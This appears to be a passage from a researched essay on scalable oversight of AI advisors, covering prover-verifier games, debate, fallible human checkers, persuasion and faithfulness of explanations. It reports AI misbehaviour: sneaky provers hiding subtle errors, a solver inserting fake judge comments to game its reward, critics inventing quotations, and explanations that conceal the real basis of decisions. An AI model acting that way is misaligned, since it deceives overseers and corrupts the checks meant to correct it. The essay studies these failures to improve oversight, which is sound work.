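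*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations helped people learn a task. Explanations written by a language model gave people no advantage over working the task out for themselves, although other language models had rated these long, well-organised explanations highly. Trainers who use a language model as the grader therefore risk rewarding explanations that teach people nothing extra. Short explanations by human experts, which stated the main decision rule and little else, helped people who had started with better scores, but this comparison between subgroups was exploratory and needs repeating.

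The river authority could settle the question by changing its trial slightly. It would show two groups of officials the same forecasts, but one group would get reasons from an advisor trained only on answers, and the other would get reasons from an advisor trained on reasoning steps as well.

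## Paying for solutions a weaker reader can check

A trainer can reward legibility, which is how easily a weaker reader can follow and check reasoning, by using a weaker model as the grader. A step grader that is strong in hydrology will accept "Saturated catchment, so the runoff coefficient is near 1". A weaker one may reject it, so the advisor has to explain why saturation leads to a high coefficient.

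Rewarding answers alone can make solutions unreadable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began including several ways of solving the problem in each solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible while the answers stayed right. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on this model's solutions as on those from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

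### The game, round by round

A strong model rewarded only for convincing a weak one may learn to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore had the strong model, called the prover, practise deception openly so that the weak one, called the verifier, could learn to resist it. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers.
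2. The verifier learns from equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to give the right ones higher scores.
3. The prover trains in two roles. When told to be helpful, it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. When told to be sneaky, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's examples, start both models afresh, and repeat.

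Each trick works for at most one round, so the sneaky solutions have to become subtler. An early one, for a problem about selling lemonade, rambled about the seller's relatives. Two rounds later, a sneaky solution divided 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it gave the answer as four gallons of paint instead of three.

The aim is a prover and verifier with two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even when an equally capable prover is trying to fool it. Soundness alone is not enough, because a verifier could achieve it by rejecting everything. In practice, researchers can only approximate both properties.

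The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for its group. These invented scores show how it works:

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

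A helpful prover can get a lower reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing than for a wrong one that it rates as somewhat convincing. That rule would be bad on the night of a storm, when the official needs the right forecast even if the explanation is clumsy. But training went worse when Kirchner and colleagues used a reward that put correctness first. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without checking the work.

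The verifier's size also matters. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, the prover learned to repeat filler such as "let us define some useful concepts". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to it.

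### What people could check, and what it cost

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different rounds, again with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written solutions. Training against a small model therefore made the solutions easier for people to check too.

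The prover's solutions became more legible, but its accuracy fell. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the final prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Models now solve nearly all problems of this kind, so the 20-point gap is a poor guide to how much accuracy a current advisor would lose.

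The evidence on deliberate deception is weaker. The main test contained honest mistakes by the helpful prover but no sneaky solutions, which appeared only in a pilot with 10 people. These participants saw the rounds in order over a month and got worse at spotting the flaws in later rounds, but fatigue could have contributed.

The people in these tests were also weak readers only because they were short of time. They could have solved the problems themselves with a few more minutes. The tests don't show whether the training would help readers who lack background knowledge, such as a town official who wouldn't know what a runoff coefficient is no matter how long they had to read.

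A wrong answer in arithmetic means the working contains a mistake, but a well-reasoned flood forecast can turn out wrong because the rain stopped early. A verifier trained on outcomes would then learn to give sound reasoning low scores. The trainer could avoid much of this by using past storms and giving the advisor the recorded rainfall, so that a wrong water level more often reflects a mistake in the reasoning.

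### Solving first and translating afterwards

A prover that has to write for a small verifier can't reason in whatever way would help it most. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its reasoning in a readable form. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026.

Researchers first trained a solver, rewarding it only for right answers, and then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote the solver's working and earned reward if it kept the solver's answer and convinced a small verifier. A sneaky translator was told the right answer and earned reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong one.

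| Model | Correct on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is biased toward the new method, because the ordinary prover had to write its final solution without working the problem out first. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the ordinary prover's low score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and report only that the samples became shorter and more structured.

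They also proved a theorem about a version of the game in which the verifier commits to a rule and the translators then respond as well as they can. The players are in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every right solution from the translator and rejects every wrong one, whoever submits it. The proof is short. A verifier that makes no mistakes gets the best possible score, so the verifier will choose a rule that leads to no mistakes. If the rule accepted any wrong solution, the sneaky translator would submit it. A translator that changed the solver's answer could earn more by keeping it.

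The proof assumes that the verifier can classify every solution perfectly, which a weak verifier can't do. A perfect verifier could also work out each answer itself and ignore the reasoning, so the game would still be in equilibrium if the translator wrote nonsense above the right answer. The theorem shows that the rewards give the players no reason to move away from the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that a small verifier will reach that goal or that anyone will be able to read the resulting solutions.

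The translator also has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The reward is supposed to stop the translator from making wrong answers look right by penalizing high verifier scores on them. But every translation that scores below average gets a fixed −2, while the penalty for a convincing translation of a wrong answer can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four, so the translator is still penalized most for being unconvincing.

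A translator would let the town keep the flood advisor's 90% accuracy and also get readable notes. But it would write readable notes for the ten wrong forecasts too. The notes also might not give the reasons that led to the forecasts, a problem discussed in a later section.

### When the checker makes mistakes

A trained verifier gives the same solution the same score every time, but an official at two in the morning might misread a gauge. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out how a fallible person should question an AI system they don't trust. In an interactive proof, an idea from computer science, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover until it can decide whether to believe a claim. The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly.

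The main example is an organiser checking an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, for example that the speaker Lee can attend both a keynote and a panel, and looks up both times. If the panel starts at 10:15 and the keynote ends at 10:30, the claim is false, however well the AI system argues for it.

Suppose a check that is done properly lets a false claim pass with a probability of at most q, and the person does it properly with a probability of at least c. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

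1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps a running total that starts at 1 and divides it by this number after every pass. They reject the claim at the first failed check and accept it once the total reaches 20. When the claim is false, the total doesn't grow on average, so it reaches 20 at most one time in 20, whatever the advisor says.

The next table applies the rule to checks that catch a false claim half the time, assuming that the advisor always supplies what the person asks for.

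| Chance of doing a check properly | Passes needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |

Human error mostly hurts true claims, because the rule compensates for the person's mistakes by requiring more passes, and every extra check is another chance to reject a good forecast by mistake. More checking would always be safer if the checker were perfect, but a person's review can be too long as well as too short, and sometimes no length is good enough.

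Random spot checks also work badly when a claim can be false in just one place. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who is 90% reliable, the rule requires 332 passes, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. The flood advisor's 400 lines of arithmetic have the same problem, since a single wrong line could ruin the forecast.

Some checks test the whole claim at once. To check a claimed product of two matrices, which are large tables of numbers, a reader can multiply both the claimed product and the original pair by a random list of 0s and 1s and compare the results. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared running this check five times with doing the full multiplication once. They wanted a method that accepted at most 5% of false claims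 and at least 90% of true ones. The five checks met both targets, accepting 3.3% of false claims and 91.1% of true ones. The full multiplication accepted 93.8% of true claims but narrowly missed the first target by accepting 6.2% of false ones. But the researchers chose the figures for how much mental effort each method takes, and the full multiplication also meets both targets if its assumed effort is halved.

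The study used simulations with two language models and no human participants. The verifier chose its own questions instead of using checks with a known chance of catching errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, judging answers from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to graduate-level science questions, accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any revision. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so an advisor trained on those verdicts would have gained nothing by being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging GPT-5.5 on the same exam, did much better, accepting 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. Before using a verifier's verdict as a reward, a trainer should measure both rates on the kind of question the advisor will face.

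An advisor can also make its advice harder to check without saying anything false, for example by burying the relevant gauge reading in a long table. A trainer could discourage this by making the verifier misread or skip some of what it checks, about as often as an official would. The advisor would then earn more reward by giving evidence that is hard to misread, though nobody appears to have tried this.

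### A proof that nobody has to understand

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, is close to an ideal verifier. It checks every inference, and neither fatigue nor persuasive writing can affect the result. Anyone who has confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim they have in mind can accept the theorem without reading the proof, but they will learn only that the theorem is true.

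In the autumn of 2026, this happened even to specialists. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* responds to an OpenAI proof that begins where one of Yuen's own papers left off. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, but still needed time to digest it. Yuen found the accompanying account of the AI's reasoning "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition where a reader would most want an explanation.

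With the schoolbook method for multiplying matrices, doubling their size multiplies the work by 8. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that a faster method exists, with a factor of about 4.8 for very large matrices, but the proof did not write the method out. On 27 October, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit version. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) proved the result again by a more elementary route. Pass isolated and generalised one of OpenAI's constructions, then showed how to combine such constructions into an ordinary step-by-step method.

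Someone who had only checked the original proof couldn't have done this. Pass used the reasons to build something the original didn't contain, which is good evidence that they reached people. But it is evidence about experts, and we don't hear from readers who tried and gave up.

Readers who understand a proof can also notice things that checking its main theorem wouldn't reveal. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat the new exponent. The paper is 111 pages long and includes a partial machine-checked proof (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found another major result in it that nobody at OpenAI had noticed, about how hard it is to tell whether every item in a list is different.

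Kirchner and colleagues' prover was told to explain each solution so as to "maximize their understanding", but its reward depended only on the verifier's score and whether the answer was right. Neither the verifier nor the human raters had to solve a new problem afterwards. A trainer who also wants understanding could add a small version of what Pass did. After the verifier accepts the flood advisor's calculation for a road with an open sluice, a smaller model would have to use its explanation to work out the water level with the sluice shut.

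## Paying the winner of a debate

An official who spot-checks the flood advisor's 400 lines of arithmetic will probably miss a single wrong line, but a second AI system that has found the mistake could point to it. This is the idea behind debate, in which two models argue before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, and the trainer rewards the model the judge believes.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the basic version:

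1. Both models see a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making statements to defend their own answer or attack the other one.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. After training, the models can stop at step 2, because the only purpose of the arguing was to make honest answers win.

The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent and the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Suppose advisor A says that its 400-line calculation gives a water level of 80 centimetres, and advisor B says the result is wrong. The judge asks A for the running total after line 200. If B agrees with that figure, the mistake must be in the last 200 lines, and otherwise it must be in the first 200. Each such question halves the number of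 lines in dispute, so after at most nine questions only one line remains, which the judge can check with a pocket calculator. If A lies about a running total, that only moves the mistake to another line.

Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with very little computing power can settle questions far harder than it could work out alone. Real debaters have limited computing power, and human judges get tired and have their own opinions, so only experiments can show whether lying is harder in practice.

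Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, where one model argues to the judge unopposed. Researchers usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

### Does the judge already have the evidence?

In the early experiments that favoured debate, the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show certified quotations from it to a judge who hasn't. Khan and colleagues found substantial gains with this design in 2024, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the gain therefore came from debaters showing the judge evidence the judge hadn't seen.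 *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, where the gains over consultancy were smaller.

An official who hasn't seen the gauge readings is like the judge who hasn't read the story, so two advisors who each quote the readings that support their case could be very useful. They will probably help less if the official can see the same readings they can.

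*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges became less accurate as lone consultants got stronger, because the judges agreed with them more often and half the answers the consultants argued for were wrong.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. In consultancy, the proposer then argued for its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model, the critic, also said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

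They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions with a score for recognising wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the work: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
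| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which is useful for training because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces the behavior that produced it.

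The researchers conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read instead of working through it. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairings is also a small sample, but a trainer can measure both conditions with little effort before relying on debate.

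The last column covers only cases where the judge reached the right verdict, and the judges may have been less independent than it suggests. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update by the same researchers, reports that Qwen3.5-35B's recall on the coding problems was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but the researchers think much of the gain came from the judge "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic.

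The update added mathematics, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. One of the new successes, on mathematics, looks weaker when compared with a judge who sees only the solution. As the judge, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 with a debate, 0.682 with a consultant and 0.750 with the solution alone, so debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's advocacy lowered the judge's score.

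Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the three original pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full exchange. A designer who only needs a label of right or wrong can use a single critique.

One reader objected that this was a grader with extra help rather than adversarial debate. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and neither model had been trained to win. The results therefore show how useful a second opinion is, but not what happens when the second model is rewarded for objecting.

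### Training the models to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against copies of themselves, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether the reward also improves the answers.

The researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model took turns as solver and critic. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy as a solver without a critic.

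The solver without a critic soon learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model rewarded on the true answers. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the small two-point gain because a trainer without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

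The critic also had to be restrained. When the researchers set no word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time, because long text impressed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training. By the end it rarely did, since it earned nothing by agreeing, and it complained about ambiguities in the question instead.

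Kenton and colleagues also tried a judge that couldn't reason privately and had to answer in under 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply improved this judge's verdicts, though it had made no difference with the ordinary judge. A judge that can't check quotations probably needs someone to point out the false ones.

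*Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The judge stayed the same throughout both experiments, so a trick that worked once kept working. A prover-verifier game retrains the verifier on each trick so that it stops working, and a trainer could try the same with a debate judge.

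### What happens with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Each person gave an initial answer, questioned either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or a lone consultant over three rounds, and then answered again.

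In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 act as debater and consultant on little-known developments in science and technology. They chose people so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each person saw a single debate or consultancy. One group then answered a different question on the same topic as the debate.

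| Trial | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lone consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Lone consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate beat consultancy in both trials. In the second, the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished 9 points apart. With roughly a hundred people or fewer in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

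When a consultant in the first trial argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one, the person switched about half the time. Debate protected people with mainstream views by making such switches less common. They occurred in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of all consultancy sessions. Among sceptics, the two formats led to similar changes of mind. The explanations in Graeber and colleagues' experiment did not protect people from giving up right answers for wrong ones.

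A town whose flood advisor is right 90% of the time may do better to consult it alone than to hold a debate. Based on Rahman and colleagues' figures, people ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the lone consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If the same rates held for the flood advisor, people would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate, which always gives the wrong side an equal hearing. The two methods would do equally well with an advisor that is right about 70% of the time. These figures are rough, because people might respond differently to a consultant with a known record. They still suggest using debate for training, or for advice from a source of unknown reliability.

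Training takes many thousands of verdicts, so a trainer will probably want an AI judge, but Carro and colleagues found that debate didn't consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A designer therefore can't assume that a format that helps human judges will also help AI judges.

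### Arguments too long to refute

Advisor B could expose the mistake in the 400 lines because it knew what each running total should be. Often nobody knows. Suppose an advisor divides the land above a road into 1,000 fields and states the most water that each will shed. Its conclusion that the road will stay dry needs all 1,000 statements to be true. If each is 99.9% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

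1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Suppose an advisor makes an argument with 1,000 parts, one of which is wrong. The opponent can see that the argument probably contains a mistake, but it can't tell which part is wrong. If it challenges one at random, the judge will find that part sound 999 times in 1,000 and award the debate to the advisor. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't reject every argument with 1,000 parts, because a sound one would look the same.

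A dishonest advisor could exploit this by breaking an easy question into pieces that nobody can check. Such arguments can also arise without any plan. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, say this happened in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020, and they expect training to drift towards such arguments in some settings.

Their remedy, first published in 2025, changes the opponent's job:

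1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. It can give every field a probability of 99.9%, which implies only a 37% chance that the whole argument holds. The prover then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. A prover that knows no more about the fields than the estimator does can't show this, so it loses.

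Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against any false argument while using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

The example of the fields shows why this condition is necessary. Suppose all 1,000 statements are true and the prover knows it. It can object that 99.9% should be 100%, but no judge could settle such a small difference over one field, so the prover loses with a true argument. It would do better with five independent gauges, any three of which are enough to show that the road will stay dry. If each gauge is 95% reliable, the conclusion is 99.9% certain, and if the estimator lowers its figure for each gauge to 90%, the conclusion is still 99.1% certain.

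An unstable argument is harmless if the prover can find a stable one for the same conclusion. But some true conclusions may have only unstable arguments, and the method rejects those conclusions. Rejecting a true conclusion is the safer mistake when the conclusion is that a road will stay dry, but it is dangerous when the conclusion is that the road will flood.

The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions where either answer has a proof that someone could check with enough time and access to human judgment. It describes players who already play nearly as well as they can, and doesn't show that training will produce them. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full test with trained language models.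 They present it as a case of misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### What the judge is left knowing

Debate is efficient because the judge has to check very little. In the halving game, the judge settles a dispute over 400 lines by checking one of them. In prover-estimator debate, the judge rules on one small claim at the end of a long chain of claims. An official can therefore confirm that line 217 should read 46, not 48, and award the debate correctly without knowing why the river is rising.

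The payment depends only on the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the general point that different true claims can lead the judge to the same correct verdict. A debater might win with "The gauge reads 212 centimetres and the road floods at 200" or "After nine wet days the ground is full, so tonight's rain will run straight into the river". Both are true and earn the same reward, but only the second will help the official with a different road next month. If the first is easier for the judge to check, training will favour it.

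Kenton and colleagues also told their judge to decide whether the final answer was right, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so a lucky answer could win. They tried asking a solver without a critic for short numbered steps, which ought to help a reader, but it did worse than the ordinary solver. Even if a debate scheme succeeds, the listener may not get reasons once training is over, because the finished advisor can give its answer and stop.

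Debate may still teach something that an ordinary explanation doesn't. An official who watches one advisor refute another's argument about the sluice gate sees a specific mistake and how to catch it. Carro and colleagues' related question gives a first hint of whether such lessons carry over. In one example, people read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and were then asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could make a good guess.

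The researchers conclude that the benefit appeared to transfer, but the evidence is weak. The 58.4% score on the related question wasn't significantly better than guessing. It was close to the 57.6% on the original question, but the true difference could be more than 13 points in either direction. The example also requires remembering only one fact, whereas the flood official needs a method that works on new roads.

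### How persuasive the debaters could be

Rewarding debaters according to a judge's verdict gives them an incentive to become persuasive, and AI systems are already more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text message with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

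The debaters moved people by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them by a further 4.6. Coaching the debaters by having them practise against the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

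The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it said. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well. Inaccurate claims were also linked just as strongly to people's feeling that they had learned a lot, which is another reason not to base an advisor's reward on the listener's own rating.

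The usual reply is that a debater faces an equally persuasive opponent who can expose its false claims. Rahman and colleagues' results support this, since an opponent cut harmful changes of mind by more than half among people with mainstream views. But the models in that study weren't trained to win. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, on policy questions that often have no right answer, so their results don't show how much an opponent would help. An opponent cancels out a debater's persuasiveness only if the two sides are equally easy to argue. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic won almost every time until the researchers limited the length of its arguments.

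Word limits are therefore a sensible precaution, because they restrict the volume of text that made the AI so persuasive. However, they also restrict explanation. An advisor with 100 words can tell the official that the ground is full, but may not have room to explain how to recognize this next time.

### A test for judges after the debate

The river authority could find out whether debate passes on reasons by repeating its earlier trial, with an unaided test straight away and another some weeks later, for these four groups:

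| Group | What the officials see |
|---|---|
| 1 | The advisor's answer |
| 2 | The answer and one advisor's reasons |
| 3 | A debate between two advisors |
| 4 | One advisor's account of the case for each side, as long as the debate |

Without the fourth group, the authority couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the contest or just from hearing both sides. The later test matters because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An official's understanding of a method should last longer than that. If it doesn't, the debate probably changed the official's mind without teaching much.

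The test should also include a few new rationales, each with a flaw for the officials to find, because watching debates might make people better at spotting bad arguments even if it teaches them no hydrology. With 215 officials in each group, as before, the trial would need 860 in total.

The authority should run the trial twice, once before the debaters are trained on verdicts and once after. Before that training, models explain things partly out of habit, and the reward does nothing to preserve that habit. If judges reach more correct verdicts with the trained debaters but score lower on the new roads, the reward has improved the verdicts and made the explanations worse.

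## Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones

An advisor can win a debate or teach a good lesson with a reason that played no part in producing its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match what produced the answer. The flood advisor in the first section wrote a sound paragraph about soaked ground, but the paragraph was unfaithful because the advisor had based its answer on the length of the official's message.

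Whether an advisor's stated reasons are its real ones hardly matters in a mathematics lesson, because a pupil can reuse a correct proof even if the advisor remembered the answer and made up the proof afterwards. It matters much more to an official deciding whether to trust tomorrow's river forecast. The official needs the rationale to be accurate about the advisor's reasoning as well as the river, because an unfaithful rationale gives no warning of when the advisor will fail.

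### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Nobody can read an advisor's real reasons directly, so researchers test whether its stated reasons help predict what it does next. This measure is called counterfactual simulatability.

1. The advisor answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, who can be a person or another model, sees the question, the answer and a changed version of the question. The observer predicts the advisor's answer to the changed version.
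3. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
4. The advisor answers the changed question, which settles which predictions were right.

The score is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it.

Suppose a bank's AI advisor refuses a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. In fact it decides by postcode, refusing everyone on the applicant's side of town and approving everyone on the other side. A loan officer predicts its answers to 100 changed versions of the application. Before reading the explanation, the officer assumes the answer will stay the same. Afterwards, the officer expects an approval whenever the new version shows a high income.

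| What changes in the application | Applications | Advisor's answer | Predicted correctly without the explanation | Predicted correctly with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the loan's purpose | 45 | Refuse | 45 | 45 |
| Income | 25 | Refuse | 25 | 0 |
| Postcode | 20 | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| Income and postcode | 10 | Approve | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 70 | 55 |

Reading the false explanation lowers the officer's accuracy from 70% to 55%, a score of −15 points. If the explanation had given postcode as the reason, the officer would have got all 100 right, a score of +30. Dividing each score by the 30 points of possible improvement, as in normalised learning gain, gives −0.5 for the false explanation and 1 for the true one.

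The score depends heavily on which changed questions the tester uses. On the ten applications where income and postcode change together, the false explanation raises accuracy from 0 to 100%. Incomes are higher in richer postcodes, so a tester who drew changed applications from the bank's own files might find many like these and conclude that the advisor was honest. The tester also needs applications where only income or only postcode changes.

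### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, from very small ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on two-way choices from seven datasets, such as whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease. Five other models acted as observers on 7,000 pairs of questions. Each pair had an original question and a changed one, which for most datasets was another real case that differed in at most two details.

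Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. On average, this share ranged from 43% on diabetes cases to 6% on moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight on, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It let the car go straight on and said that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to make the car swerve, killing the men.

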